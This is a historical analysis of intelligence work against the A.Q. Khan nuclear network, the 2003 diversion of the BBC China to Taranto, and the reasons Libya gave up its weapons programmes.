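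The agencies had clearly obtained documents from inside the network as well as watching it from outside. On 25 September 2003 Tenet met Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him blueprints and drawings that should have been in a vault in Islamabad. He said of Khan's sales, "We know this because we stole them from him" (Tobey 2017, *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*). Satellites could not have supplied this kind of proof. In the summer of 2001 they had shown missile parts being loaded onto a Pakistani aircraft outside Pyongyang. Analysts assumed that Pakistan was paying with nuclear technology, but they had no hard evidence.

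The British inquiry attributed the success to a team that worked on the network for years and to an early decision that the British agencies would share all their information at working level, however sensitive. It also acknowledged that luck played some part in the breakthrough.

Press reports have named Urs Tinner, the supervisor at SCOPE, as a CIA recruit, but neither inquiry's published findings identify an informant. The claim would help explain why the agencies could follow the Malaysian parts so closely but miss Turkish-made parts on the same ship. It could also explain why he removed drawings and a hard disk from the factory, though a supplier hiding an illegal contract might have done the same. It is hard to reconcile with his brother Marco's statement that Urs did not know what the goods were for. The agencies were also reporting on the Libyan deal two years before he became a consultant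 at SCOPE in April 2002, so he cannot have been their only source unless he was already an informant well before then. The Tinners later faced a criminal case in Switzerland, which gave them a reason to stress any help they had given the CIA.

The officials who have told this story had reasons to present it favourably. Tenet first described the penetration publicly on 5 February 2004, the day after Khan's confession, in a speech about Iraq's weapons programmes, a subject on which the CIA's record was under attack. He later used his memoirs to defend the decision to wait. Tobey published his article in the CIA's own journal and drew on interviews with nine former officials who had direct experience of the Libyan case. The British inquiry conceded that it had picked cases that could be discussed publicly because of earlier disclosures, which meant they were bound to be at least partly successful.

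Even so, we can trust the central claim, because when Libya opened its programme in 2004, inspectors found much of the equipment the agencies had said was there, including the uranium hexafluoride. This doesn't show whether the agencies were right to wait.

### What inspectors, licensing officers and customs contributed

The IAEA began to trace Khan's network by a different route. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and the agency began asking how Iran had acquired its centrifuges. Dawn's *Centrifuges smuggled to Dubai* reported that inspectors had found evidence of Pakistani machines at Iranian sites. In September 2003, a month before the seizure of the *BBC China*, the agency's board asked all countries to help explain Iran's purchases. Albright and Hinderstein read "all countries" as diplomatic code for Pakistan.

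The inspections therefore limited how long the CIA and MI6 could keep watching in secret. Khan's partners could also read about Natanz, and might have destroyed their records or stopped communicating. But inspectors reached this point 16 years after Iran's first purchase, and only after somebody had told them where to look. They normally received little information about a country's imports.

Licensing failed partly because no official saw more than a fragment of the trade. A company might apply to export a machine tool to a plausible buyer in Turkey, and the official handling the application would have no way to connect it with an order for metal in Singapore. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group told each other when they refused an important export, but not when they approved one, and they did not routinely report refusals to the IAEA. The network mostly bought goods that nobody had refused,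 many of which needed no licence, so sharing refusals did little to help find it.

Customs records had a similar weakness, because trans-shipment through Dubai hid the real buyer. The name of a trading firm there would have helped only an officer who already knew the firm was suspect.

These institutions became much more useful once investigators had names. British customs officers and European governments used intelligence to stop goods bound for Libya's weapons programmes. In April 2003 German authorities intercepted a ship in the Suez Canal carrying aluminium tubes to North Korea, apparently for P-2 centrifuge casings. Governments belatedly sent the IAEA records of dual-use exports to Iran and Libya, which inspectors could compare with the equipment they found. The inspectors also worked out that the P-2 drawings in Iran and Libya had the same origin, which linked two cases that the network's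 customers had every reason to keep separate. In May 2004 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members should adopt a "catch-all" rule, which lets a government block an unlisted item that may be going to a nuclear weapons programme.

### Watching or acting

Tenet argued that a premature raid would remove only the visible part of the network. In the passage of his memoirs that Tobey quotes, he admits that the natural instinct is to act on the first scrap of evidence. But he says an agency has to resist this and follow the links, so that it can remove a network "root and branch" and stop it growing back. The British government also put off action, because it wanted to know how far the network extended and what Khan's other customers had received.

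The network kept shipping goods in the meantime. The table compares what the agencies learned with what the network did. The first comes from the JIC's assessments and the WMD Commission, and the second mainly from reconstructions by Laufer and the IAEA.

| Period | What the agencies learned | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Khan was supplying a customer thought to be Libya. By September the network was expanding to mass-produce parts. | Sent Libya two sample P-2 centrifuges and took an order for thousands more |
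| 2001 | With foreign help, Libya could have a nuclear weapon as early as 2007, by an American estimate. | Delivered most of Libya's uranium hexafluoride and signed the contract with SCOPE |
| Early to mid-2002 | Khan ran the business through associates in Dubai, including Tahir, and had production in Malaysia. He was central to Libya's whole programme. | Had passed bomb documents to Libya by early in the year and began production at SCOPE |
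| Late 2002 to October 2003 | Intelligence identified banks and shipping companies. By January 2003 the JIC was particularly worried about Libya's progress. | Shipped four consignments from Malaysia to Dubai and sent parts on to Libya |

Transfers to North Korea may also have continued until 2003, although Pakistan says they stopped in 2001.

Tobey writes that the CIA tried to reduce the risk by watching Khan so closely that he could do little harm. The table does not support this. Inspectors later removed the centrifuge parts and the uranium from Libya, so the delay did little lasting damage there. But anyone who held the bomb documents could have copied them, and nobody can be certain of having recovered every copy. Nobody recovered what went to North Korea either.

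The American estimate that Libya could have a bomb by 2007 also makes the decision to wait look riskier than it turned out to be. Two years before making that estimate, analysts had put the date at 2015, and before 1999 they had regarded Libya as "an inept bungler". New intelligence about its purchases then pushed them towards the worst case. The WMD Commission concluded that analysts often confused buying equipment with being able to use it, and a national estimate in 2004 called the 2007 date unrealistic. The good outcome was partly due to the incompetence of Libya's engineers, which the agencies had underestimated. While they waited, they believed that Libya might be six years or less from a bomb.

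Few people knew enough about the operation to argue for acting sooner. Tenet often briefed only the president on it, and he counted it among the CIA's most closely held secrets. Secrecy protected the sources, but it also meant that largely the same people collected the intelligence and judged the value of collecting more.

### Would earlier action have been better?

The effect of arresting Khan would have depended on the date. An arrest in the autumn of 1975 might have kept him from taking his blueprints and list of suppliers to Pakistan. It would not have stopped the programme entirely, since a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium had been trying to buy inverters from a Dutch company since August. A conviction would also have been difficult. When Dutch prosecutors tried Khan in the 1980s, their case rested on two letters he had written to a former colleague asking for details of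 centrifuge components. But Khan's employers could have taken him off secret work earlier, or stopped him carrying documents home, without a conviction.

If Lubbers was right about 1986, the Dutch had a second chance to stop Khan just before the first sale to Iran. Stopping him then would have come too late to prevent Pakistan's bomb, but it might have disrupted the export business at the start. The disruption might have been limited, though, because his European partners had the contacts and, in Corera's view, largely drove the Iranian deal.

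The case for acting sooner is strongest for the early 1990s. Albright and Hinderstein think it unlikely that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without the network. By 2000 the main known deliveries to Iran were over, and Iran has acknowledged meetings with the suppliers only up to 1999. A raid in 2000 could not have taken back what Iran's engineers had already learned. The network therefore probably gave Iran little further help during the three years it was watched, unless it made later deliveries that inspectors have not found.

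After 2000, a move against Khan alone would probably not have stopped the Libyan project. Musharraf forced Khan out of his laboratory in March 2001, partly because he suspected him of selling technology, but Khan kept control through his associates in Dubai. The project went ahead, and SCOPE signed its contract nine months later. An early arrest would have left Tahir, the workshops and the stored goods in place, and the agencies did not yet know about all of them. Musharraf would also have been reluctant to arrest a national hero without overwhelming proof.

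By July 2002 this argument had weakened. The agencies had identified Tahir, the Dubai base and the production in Malaysia, and SCOPE had not yet shipped anything. Acting at that point would have kept SCOPE's parts out of Libya. Waiting another 15 months gave the agencies details of banks and shipping companies, and eventually a cargo they could show to the Libyans. The cargo proved very useful because Libya had begun secret talks about its weapons in March 2003, but nobody could have counted on those talks in July 2002.

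The extra time did not give the agencies a complete picture either. They missed the Turkish parts on the *BBC China*, and police did not reach Tradefin's containers for almost another year. Albright and Hinderstein add that news of the seizure came out too early and may have prompted members of the network to destroy evidence. If so, poor coordination at the end lost some of the evidence the agencies had waited to collect.

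Governments could stop individual shipments while continuing to watch the rest of the network, and Britain and its partners did this with some goods bound for Libya. Each seizure risked alerting the suppliers, but it also limited the harm the network could do while they waited. Waiting was reasonable in 2000, when the agencies had incomplete information. By late 2002 they knew enough to stop the Malaysian consignments, and the published evidence does not show that letting all four leave the factory was worth the risk.

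## What happened to the BBC China?

The last of the four Malaysian consignments left the SCOPE factory in August 2003. RUSI identifies it as the cargo that American and Italian officials removed from the *BBC China* two months later. Tahir sent the parts on from Dubai in five 40-foot containers bound for Tripoli.

The network hid the cargo mainly through its paperwork. Tobey writes that the ship's manifest described the contents as "used machine parts". American officials said the cargo was not on the manifest, according to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya’s hand*. Both versions could be true if the officials meant only that no entry mentioned centrifuges. The network usually repacked goods in Dubai, but these parts were still in wooden boxes with the logo of SCOPE, the Malaysian factory. Anyone who opened a box would have seen that the parts were new, but would not necessarily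 have recognised them as centrifuge parts.

### The diversion to Taranto

The intelligence services learned in late September that the ship was carrying centrifuge parts, according to HeraldNet. Stopping the ship would warn Khan, and Tobey says this is why Bush and Tenet spoke to Musharraf first, in New York on 24 and 25 September, hoping to end Khan's career before he could flee. Tenet proposed joint steps against the network, and Musharraf said he would take care of it.

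By early October the ship had passed through the Suez Canal and was less than two days from Libya. The United States asked the German government for help, and the German shipping company agreed to divert the ship to Taranto, a port in southern Italy. A US Navy ship escorted it there, according to DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted unloaded, and US military trucks drove the containers to a guarded warehouse nearby.

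Tobey dates the operation to 3 October, while RUSI and Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) give 4 October. Officials may have searched the ship the day after it arrived, since the Malaysian date refers specifically to the search. The authorities then let the ship go. It ran aground on the South African coast a year later and was a total loss.

### Who had to agree?

Tobey and RUSI both call the *BBC China* German-flagged. Boese, in *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented*, calls it German-owned, and other accounts say it was registered in Antigua and Barbuda. The Caribbean registration is probably correct. German owners often register their ships abroad, and a writer who knew that the owner was German could easily assume that the flag was too. A writer would be less likely to name Antigua and Barbuda by mistake. Tobey's account also fits a foreign flag, because he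 explains Germany's consent by saying that the ship's owners lived there, and a German flag would have been a better reason.

The flag matters because a ship on the high seas is under the jurisdiction of the country where it is registered. Other countries may stop it without that country's permission only on a few grounds, such as piracy, slavery or having no nationality, as RUSI's *US Boarding Russian-Flagged Oil Tanker Breaks Precedent* explains, and carrying centrifuge parts is not one of them. Germany could have authorised a boarding at sea if the ship had been German-flagged, but it was registered in Antigua and Barbuda, so only that country's government could do so. To get its permission, the Americans would have had to share a closely held secret with another government when the ship was less than two days from Libya.

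They avoided the problem by going to the company that owned the ship, which could send it to any port that would take it. Once the ship was in Taranto, the Italian authorities had jurisdiction to search it. Germany's help was valuable because the company was likely to listen to the German government. The captain sailed into port, and officials came aboard there. The naval escort may have discouraged him or the company from changing their minds. Some press reports said that agents had "seized" the freighter, but none of these accounts describes a forced boarding.

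DW names the ship's owner as BBC Chartering and Logistic. The name suggests that the company hires out ships and may not own them, but whoever ordered the ship to be redirected clearly had the authority to do so.

This method needs a cooperative shipping company. Tahir told Malaysian police that he sent used centrifuges to Iran in the mid-1990s on a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. Western governments would have had little hope of persuading that company to send its ship to an Italian port. Tahir put Libya's parts on a German company's ship, which made them much easier to stop.

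American officials later presented the operation as a success for the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which Bush had launched in May 2003 as a voluntary arrangement among states to stop weapons-related shipments. Others involved dispute this, and the diversion used powers that the ship's owner and the Italian authorities already had.

### What the containers held

The Malaysian police report gives counts for nine types of aluminium part from the containers. The counts add up to 25,442, close to the figure of 25,000 in the Taipei Times. The parts included 2,208 casings, enough for about a fifth of the 10,000 centrifuges Libya had ordered. But the seizure removed only around 2.5 per cent of the million or so parts in the order.

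American officials told reporters that the cargo was worth tens of millions of dollars. This is hard to reconcile with SCOPE's whole contract, which was worth $3.4 million. The officials may have been thinking of the much higher price charged to Libya, but even then the figure looks high for one consignment of ordinary machined parts.

Much of Libya's order had already arrived. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) reports that Libya had a large number of P-2 components by December 2003. Inspectors found them still in unopened boxes in January 2004. If SCOPE's first three consignments were about the same size as the last and all reached Libya, the country already had casings for more than 6,000 centrifuges.

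Stopping one ship could not recover what Libya already had. Earlier deliveries had included centrifuges and uranium hexafluoride, though the network had sent only three cylinders of the hexafluoride after agreeing to supply 20 tonnes. Libya also had two compact disks of drawings and manuals for both the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges.

### What got through

In May 2004 the IAEA reported that one more container of P-2 components had reached Libya in March after it "escaped the attention" of the authorities who stopped the *BBC China*. The officials at Taranto had the numbers of particular containers, which may explain why they missed this one. Libya told the agency about the container, which had left Libya by the time of the report.

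Press accounts disagree about where these components came from. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) says they came from Malaysia and stayed on the ship when it left Italy. A Reuters report in the Business Recorder quotes an expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation, who said they had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai. Turkey is more likely, because Tahir told Malaysian police that the *BBC China* was also carrying aluminium castings and a dynamo from Gunas Jireh, one of his Turkish suppliers, and that nobody had stopped them. The Mail & Guardian may have assumed that the missed container had the same origin as the seized ones. Tahir's description doesn't fit perfectly, though. He said Jireh's goods were for Libya's own workshop, Machine Shop 1001, while the IAEA described centrifuge components.

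The container's arrival date is also strange. Arms Control Today and the Mail & Guardian both report that the missed container was on the *BBC China* in October. The ship was then less than two days from Libya, and neither account explains why the container took another five months to arrive. The IAEA does not explicitly say the container was on the ship, so it may have travelled separately.

Tahir described another Turkish shipment that would fit this better. He said that two weeks after the seizure he arranged for electrical cabinets and a voltage regulator from Selim Alguadis to go to Libya through Dubai, and that they arrived without obstruction. But these were not centrifuge components in the usual sense. The agencies may have missed two or three consignments, and the IAEA's report confirms one of them.

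The Malaysian police used Tahir's claims to cast doubt on the whole operation. They said it should be "viewed with scepticism" and found it surprising that no one had taken action over the Turkish goods. But the police were defending a Malaysian company, so they had reason to draw attention to suppliers elsewhere. Their report does not show that anyone let the Turkish goods through on purpose. The simpler explanation is that the CIA and MI6 knew much more about SCOPE than about the Turkish workshops.

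By March 2004 Libya had renounced its weapons programmes and had inspectors in the country, so it had little reason to hide a container. Its openness still mattered because the American and British agencies had failed to detect the shipment. A diplomat from a country on the IAEA's board told Reuters that other orders placed before the renunciation might still be on their way. Libyan officials told the IAEA that some centrifuge goods had never reached them.

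### Keeping the seizure quiet

The American government did not announce the seizure. RUSI quotes Tenet as later saying that the CIA was delighted but "reluctant to make too big a deal of it at the time". Dawn reported that the State Department confirmed the operation on 31 December, after the Wall Street Journal had published details. Libya had renounced its programmes on 19 December.

Even then, American officials would not say who had supplied the parts. They insisted that the shipment had not come from Pakistan, which was accurate about where the parts were made but misleading about who had organised the sale.

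The secrecy may have kept the network from reacting at first. If Tahir did send the Turkish electrical equipment two weeks after the seizure, he either had not heard about the five containers or did not think their loss put him in danger. According to the Malaysian police, SCOPE's staff did not know about the search. Urs Tinner left the factory that month, but the police report does not say whether he had heard the news.

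### Evidence that could be shown to others

The CIA and MI6 already knew a great deal about the Libyan order, but they could not use most of it openly without putting their sources at risk. RUSI argues that the seized parts let the two governments demonstrate what they knew without revealing some of the ways they had learned it. This is mostly convincing, because a customs search or a tip from a shipping agent could also have led to the parts, so showing them gave away less than showing a stolen document would have.

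The Americans had already taken that risk with Pakistan when Tenet showed Musharraf the stolen blueprints. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, went to Islamabad on 6 October, just after the seizure, and urged Musharraf to act against Khan. Tobey says Armitage brought even stronger evidence than Tenet had, but doesn't say how much of it came from the ship.

On 7 October a British intelligence officer told the Libyans about the seizure and presented evidence that their enrichment programme was still running. The Libyans answered that people who knew nothing about the secret talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. That could be true of the order, which Libya placed after September 2000, but it is a less convincing explanation for parts that left Malaysia five months after the talks started. Libya then agreed to let American and British experts visit from 19 October.

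*They Will Laugh at Us*, a book chapter on the talks, finds that Libya withheld anything it thought would incriminate it and admitted only what the American and British officers showed they already knew. Physical evidence was therefore especially useful, since intelligence the officers had to keep secret would have produced no admissions. How far the seizure influenced Libya's decision to disarm is still disputed.

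IAEA officials explained the seizure differently, telling the Mail & Guardian they believed that Muammar Gaddafi, Libya's leader, had told the Americans about the shipment to show good faith. If so, it is hard to see why his officials needed an excuse for the shipment on 7 October. The CIA and MI6 had also known about the production in Malaysia since 2002, so they did not need Gaddafi to tell them about it. The IAEA had no part in the secret talks, so its officials were probably not in a good position to know.

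The seizure also gave the CIA and MI6 evidence to take to Malaysia. The boxes with SCOPE's logo connected its factory, whose own records traced shipments only as far as Dubai, to a Libyan cargo. On 10 November officers from the two agencies told the Malaysian police about the boxes. Three days later the police briefed the prime minister, who ordered a detailed investigation even though his son was one of the factory's owners.

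## Why did Libya give up its weapons programmes?

Libya offered to end its weapons programmes in May 1999, more than four years before the seizure at Taranto, but American negotiators wanted to settle the Lockerbie bombing first. A bomb had destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988, killing 270 people. The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents in 1991. When Libya refused to hand them over, the United Nations Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to or from the country. In 1993 the Council froze Libyan funds abroad and banned sales of some oil equipment to Libya.

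### From Lockerbie to weapons

Jentleson and Whytock's *Who “Won” Libya?* traces the first Libyan approaches to early 1992, when Muammar Gaddafi's government contacted William Rogers, a former American official, and Gary Hart, a former senator. Both men found little interest in Washington. The State Department told Hart there would be no discussions until Libya surrendered the Lockerbie suspects. The victims' families had more influence over American policy than the oil companies that wanted to return to Libya.

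By 1998 African and Arab governments were pressing for an end to the sanctions, and the United States and Britain proposed a compromise in which the Lockerbie suspects would be tried in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Gaddafi worried that the two countries would use the trial to bring down his government. He handed over the suspects in April 1999, after Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, and Nelson Mandela assured him that this would not happen, and the UN suspended its sanctions. Secret talks with the United States and Britain began a month later. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, says that Libya officially offered to end its weapons programmes during the first round of talks. The Clinton administration did not see the programmes as an imminent threat and limited the talks to Lockerbie and terrorism. It suspended them in 2000 because it feared a leak during the presidential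 campaign.

Indyk told this story in 2004 to argue that disarming Libya had not required a war in Iraq, so he had a reason to make the offer sound firm. Libya did offer that October to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept its inspections, but it later ordered thousands of centrifuges from Khan. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist, calls this hedging in her paper on Libya in *To Join or Not to Join the Nuclear Club* (Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich, 2013). Reformers in the regime wanted better relations with the West, while revolutionaries and military leaders feared that concessions would leave the regime vulnerable. Gaddafi allowed both policies to continue for several years.

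The talks resumed in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September. In August 2002 a British minister, Mike O'Brien, raised the weapons with Gaddafi in Libya and received "positive assurances", according to a source cited by Jentleson and Whytock. The following month, British prime minister Tony Blair and President Bush reportedly agreed that a deal on weapons would bring normal relations. Blair wrote to Gaddafi to tell him so.

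### The talks of 2003

In March 2003 Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and Musa Kusa, Libya's head of external intelligence, told the British they wanted to "clear the air" about the weapons and asked them to bring in the Americans. A senior MI6 officer flew to Washington with the message on 20 March, the day the Iraq war began. Tenet gave the case to Steve Kappes, one of the CIA's top clandestine officers.

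Intelligence officers ran the talks rather than diplomats, partly because Kappes's task, as Tobey describes it, was to investigate whether Libya was serious, and partly for secrecy. A leak could have embarrassed Gaddafi into withdrawing, and Bush could not have defended the talks at home. Even Colin Powell, the secretary of state, did not hear of the opening until September.

At a meeting in Europe in mid-April, Kusa admitted that Libya had broken almost every arms control treaty it had signed. He suggested that Libya would give up its secret programmes but wanted a sign of good faith first, and he did not mention verification. Kappes refused to offer anything until the Americans could see for themselves. Further meetings in late May and August brought no progress on this point.

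Gaddafi received Kappes in early September in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He raged at the United States and Britain for nearly 15 minutes, then calmed down and said he wanted to "clean the file". The word "inspections" made him angry again, but he accepted that technical experts might come on "visits".

Nobody had agreed on dates or terms when the American and Italian authorities searched the *BBC China* a month later. The first experts arrived on 19 October and stayed for ten days. Their Libyan hosts did not know who they were or who had authorised the visit, and some suspected that Gaddafi was testing their loyalty. The experts won some concessions by packing their bags and threatening to leave, but they went home sure that Libya was hiding part of its nuclear work. In late November Kappes and his British counterpart confronted the Libyans with more evidence. On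 a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, the Libyans admitted to having a nuclear weapons programme, stocks of mustard and nerve agent, and bomb design documents from Khan.

Diplomats joined the talks only at the end. On 16 December Robert Joseph of the US National Security Council and William Ehrman of the British Foreign Office met the Libyans in London and asked for a public statement. The Libyans wanted to discuss sanctions first, and their three-paragraph draft did not mention banned weapons. After six hours they agreed to name each category of weapon. Blair telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December to press for a clear text, and the Libyan foreign minister read out the final version the next day. Salama quotes it at length in *Was Libyan WMD Disarmament a Significant Success for Nonproliferation?* In it, the government blamed its weapons on the Cold War and on neighbours who had ignored its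 calls for a region free of such weapons, and insisted it was giving them up "with its own free will".

### How close was Libya to a bomb?

Libya had been trying to get a nuclear weapon since 1970, when Gaddafi's deputy asked China to sell it one. In the early 1980s it hired a foreign expert to develop a centrifuge, but he left about ten years later without producing one that worked. In 1986 it bought a uranium conversion plant from a Japanese company. Libyan technicians assembled part of the plant but never operated it.

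Libya's three small P-1 cascades were designed for 9, 19 and 64 machines. Salama lists the smallest as complete, contrary to the IAEA's 2008 report. He also lists parts for another 128 machines, which brings the total to the 220 that the network supplied in 1997. He estimates that Libya would have needed more than three times as many to make enough material for one bomb in a year.

The P-2 order looked much more impressive than it was, because Libya had around 4,000 centrifuge casings but no rotors to put in them. In March 2004 the American government displayed some of this equipment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and officials spoke of more than 4,000 centrifuges. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, objected that these were only casings. He doubted that more than two had rotors, and accused the White House of exaggerating to claim credit.

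Uranium was another bottleneck. Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of ore concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981, but it could not turn this into uranium hexafluoride, and its Japanese plant was not designed to do so. The hexafluoride it had bought was roughly a third of what Salama estimates one bomb requires, so Libya would have depended on the network for more.

IAEA inspectors thought Libya was three to four years from starting the centrifuge plant, according to Braut-Hegghammer. Libya would also have had to find people to run it, since the regime had trained only a few capable nuclear scientists. Saif al-Islam and the programme's head, Matuq Muhammad Matuq, were more optimistic, and each told her that Libya had been five years from a weapon. In the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, she calls this estimate clearly unrealistic but adds that the regime's leaders may have believed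 it when they made their decision.

### Removal and verification

American and British teams removed the most sensitive items first. In January 2004 an American transport aircraft took away the uranium hexafluoride, important centrifuge parts and the guidance sets of Libya's longest-range missiles. In March a ship took the missiles, the conversion plant, 38 tons of special steel and components for thousands of centrifuges. The teams also supervised the destruction of more than 3,000 empty chemical munitions.

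Donald Mahley, who led the operation in Libya, contrasted it with the United Nations inspections in Iraq, where inspectors had to extract information from an unwilling government. In Libya, the order to cooperate had reached the officials on the ground, and they usually took his teams wherever they asked to go. *One Year Later in Libya* (Cirincione and Prasad, 2004) counts ten previously undisclosed nuclear sites that Libya opened to international officials.

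The IAEA checked Libya's account separately. On 29 December 2003, Libya agreed to apply an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, before the protocol was legally in force. In March 2004 the agency's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement. The Security Council can act against states that do this, but the board reported the case to the Council "for information purposes only" and commended Libya for correcting the breach.

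The agency's final assessment, in 2008, was favourable but cautious. The agency found Libya's account of the P-2 order "consistent", meaning that it matched all the information the agency had. It found Libya's account of the nuclear programme as a whole "not inconsistent", meaning that it could not fully confirm the account but had no credible evidence against it. So much of the work had been done in secret, over so many years, that inspectors could not reconstruct all of it.

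Gaddafi did cheat on chemical weapons. After his fall in 2011, the interim government found several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent that he had never declared and that the American and British teams had missed. Almost a decade after the announcement, only about half of the chemicals he had declared had been destroyed. Tobey reports no similar discovery in the nuclear programme, whose equipment had left the country within months.

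### Sanctions and the wish for normal relations

If Libya disarmed to escape sanctions, it should have started making offers when the sanctions hurt, and closed a deal once its weapons were the main remaining obstacle to lifting them. The record fits this well. Libya made its first approaches in 1992, the year the UN sanctions began. Its economy then shrank by 30 per cent in 1993 and barely grew for the next five years, although low oil prices and Gaddafi's mismanagement were also to blame. He faced a serious military revolt in 1993 and an Islamist insurgency later in the decade. In 1998 he sided with officials who wanted foreign investment against those who wanted to keep defying the West.

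But the pressure on Libya had eased by 2003. The UN had suspended its sanctions, and Libya's annual oil revenue had doubled from less than $6 billion in 1998 to an average of almost $12 billion. The separate American sanctions remained, though, and they mattered because American firms had built much of Libya's oil industry. The head of the national oil company said in 1999 that his engineers were searching junkyards for parts to recondition.

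Successive US administrations had also told Libya that it had to resolve Lockerbie first, and that its weapons would then stand in the way of normal relations. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion, which left the weapons as the main obstacle. A deal a few months later is about what one would expect. Libya's resistance to verification until then is also unsurprising, since it wanted the sanctions lifted in return for as few concessions as possible.

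### Fear after Iraq

Vice President Dick Cheney called Libya's decision "one of the great by-products" of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and pointed out that it came within days of Saddam Hussein's capture. Gaddafi reportedly told Silvio Berlusconi, the Italian prime minister, "I saw what happened in Iraq, and I was afraid." Kappes thought the Libyans were deeply impressed by how quickly a small American force had overthrown the Taliban, and Joseph sensed in London that Saddam's capture weighed on them.

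Saddam's capture explains less of Libya's decision than Cheney claimed. American soldiers found him on 13 December, the day after the second team of experts had finished its visit, and by then the Libyans had disclosed nearly everything. The capture may have made them more willing to accept a public statement, but they still bargained over the wording for days.

The invasion itself is a better explanation, since Libya approached MI6 just as it began. But if Libya was acting out of fear, we might expect its biggest concessions to have come in April and May, when American troops had just taken Baghdad. Instead, the Libyans made demands and refused verification. Jentleson and Whytock point out that the war could even have reassured Gaddafi, because it tied down American forces and aroused so much opposition abroad.

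The threat of war probably mattered most before the invasion. Braut-Hegghammer argues that the American campaign against Iraq forced Gaddafi, who had been seeking both a bomb and friendship with the West, to choose between them. This account fits his positive response to O'Brien in August 2002, but it does not explain his offers in the 1990s, made when no invasion was in prospect.

Military threats had also failed with Libya before. The American air raid of 1986 strengthened Gaddafi against his rivals at home, and Libyan-sponsored terrorism continued. Jentleson and Whytock attribute this failure to the Reagan administration's aim of removing Gaddafi, which gave him no reason to make concessions. *They Will Laugh at Us* similarly argues that Washington had to abandon regime change before any assurance it offered Libya could have any value.

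### The seizure and the state of the programme

Libya had opened talks six months before the seizure, so the seizure cannot have caused them, but it can explain the change in October. Until then the Libyans had refused to let anyone check their claims. They let in the first team 16 days after the diversion to Taranto. The WMD Commission called the interception a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes. As a further reason, Saif al-Islam said that the quiet handling of the affair had convinced his father that the Americans did not want to humiliate him.

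But Gaddafi had already accepted the idea of visits in September, so a visit might have followed anyway. The Libyans were still evasive with the experts who came in October, and made their main admissions only after the confrontation in late November. The seizure seems to have contributed to a longer effort to persuade the Libyans that the CIA and MI6 knew what they were hiding. They also learned from the seizure that their supplier was compromised, while they were still waiting for rotors.

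Another view is that Libya gave up very little. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes a programme that failed repeatedly for three decades. Anderson Peck, drawing on Braut-Hegghammer's book *Unclear Physics*, adds that Libyan officials studied the benefits and drawbacks of nuclear weapons from the late 1980s and came to see them as a passive deterrent that could achieve nothing positive.

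The programme's failure alone does not explain the timing well. A government giving up on a hopeless project would have had better moments to do it than 2003, when parts for the largest order in its history had just begun to arrive. And if Gaddafi shared his son's belief that a bomb was five years away, he thought he was surrendering something valuable. The programme's weakness may have mattered in another way, because it had few skilled people to defend it and its supporters lost the argument to officials who could promise oil investment.

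Of the four explanations, only the wish to end Libya's isolation covers the whole period from 1992 to 2003. Iraq probably made the choice more urgent from 2002, and the seizure then made it much harder for Libya to reach an agreement without full disclosure. Libya might well have reached some agreement without the seizure, but it would have had a better chance of keeping centrifuges that nobody could prove it owned.

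### What did Libya get in return?

Bush promised that Libya could rejoin the "community of nations" if it declared its programmes fully and allowed their irreversible dismantlement. He offered no other concessions in advance. The Libyans wanted a security guarantee and did not get one, though American and British negotiators signalled that they would sell Libya military equipment. According to a *Newsweek* report that Jentleson and Whytock cite, one of the last obstacles was Gaddafi's demand that the United States drop the goal of removing him, and British officials brokered an understanding on this. The Wilson Center essay, however, describes the exact promises, and each side's understanding of them, as still unclear.

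The United States rewarded Libya quickly. It lifted its ban on travel to Libya in February 2004 and began to ease economic sanctions in April. It upgraded its diplomatic mission in Tripoli in June and removed most of the remaining sanctions in September, but kept Libya on its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

The Libyan officials whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed in 2005 and 2006 felt cheated, because the deal had not revived the economy and other governments still treated Libya as a second-class member of international bodies. Many regretted giving up the weapons programmes. They also resented the suggestion that they had acted out of fear of sharing Saddam's fate. They said they had accepted the timing of the announcement because Bush and Blair needed a success after finding no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

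### The lesson of 2011

In 2011 Western governments backed a popular uprising that overthrew Gaddafi. Years earlier, his son Saif al-Islam had told Braut-Hegghammer that one of his father's greatest worries in 2003 was that, without a nuclear programme, he would be more exposed if the West ever supported a revolt against him.

Iran and North Korea publicly treated Libya's disarmament as a mistake. Ali Khamenei, as Iran's supreme leader, compared Gaddafi to a child who hands over his facilities for a piece of chocolate, in Braut-Hegghammer and Perkovich's printed translation. He said that Iran had instead increased its nuclear efforts, according to the Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya’s Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On*. North Korean officials described the Libyan deal as "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". In 2016 North Korea's state news agency wrote that Saddam and Gaddafi "could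 not escape the fate of destruction" after giving up their nuclear programmes.

In 2018, as the Trump administration prepared to negotiate with North Korea, John Bolton, the national security adviser, recommended Libya as the model. The North Korean government and a number of American analysts objected, according to the introduction to *Intelligence and Policy Community Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2018). Bolton himself had been among the officials who favoured regime change in Libya in 2003, and the British had reportedly persuaded the White House to keep him out of the negotiations for that reason.

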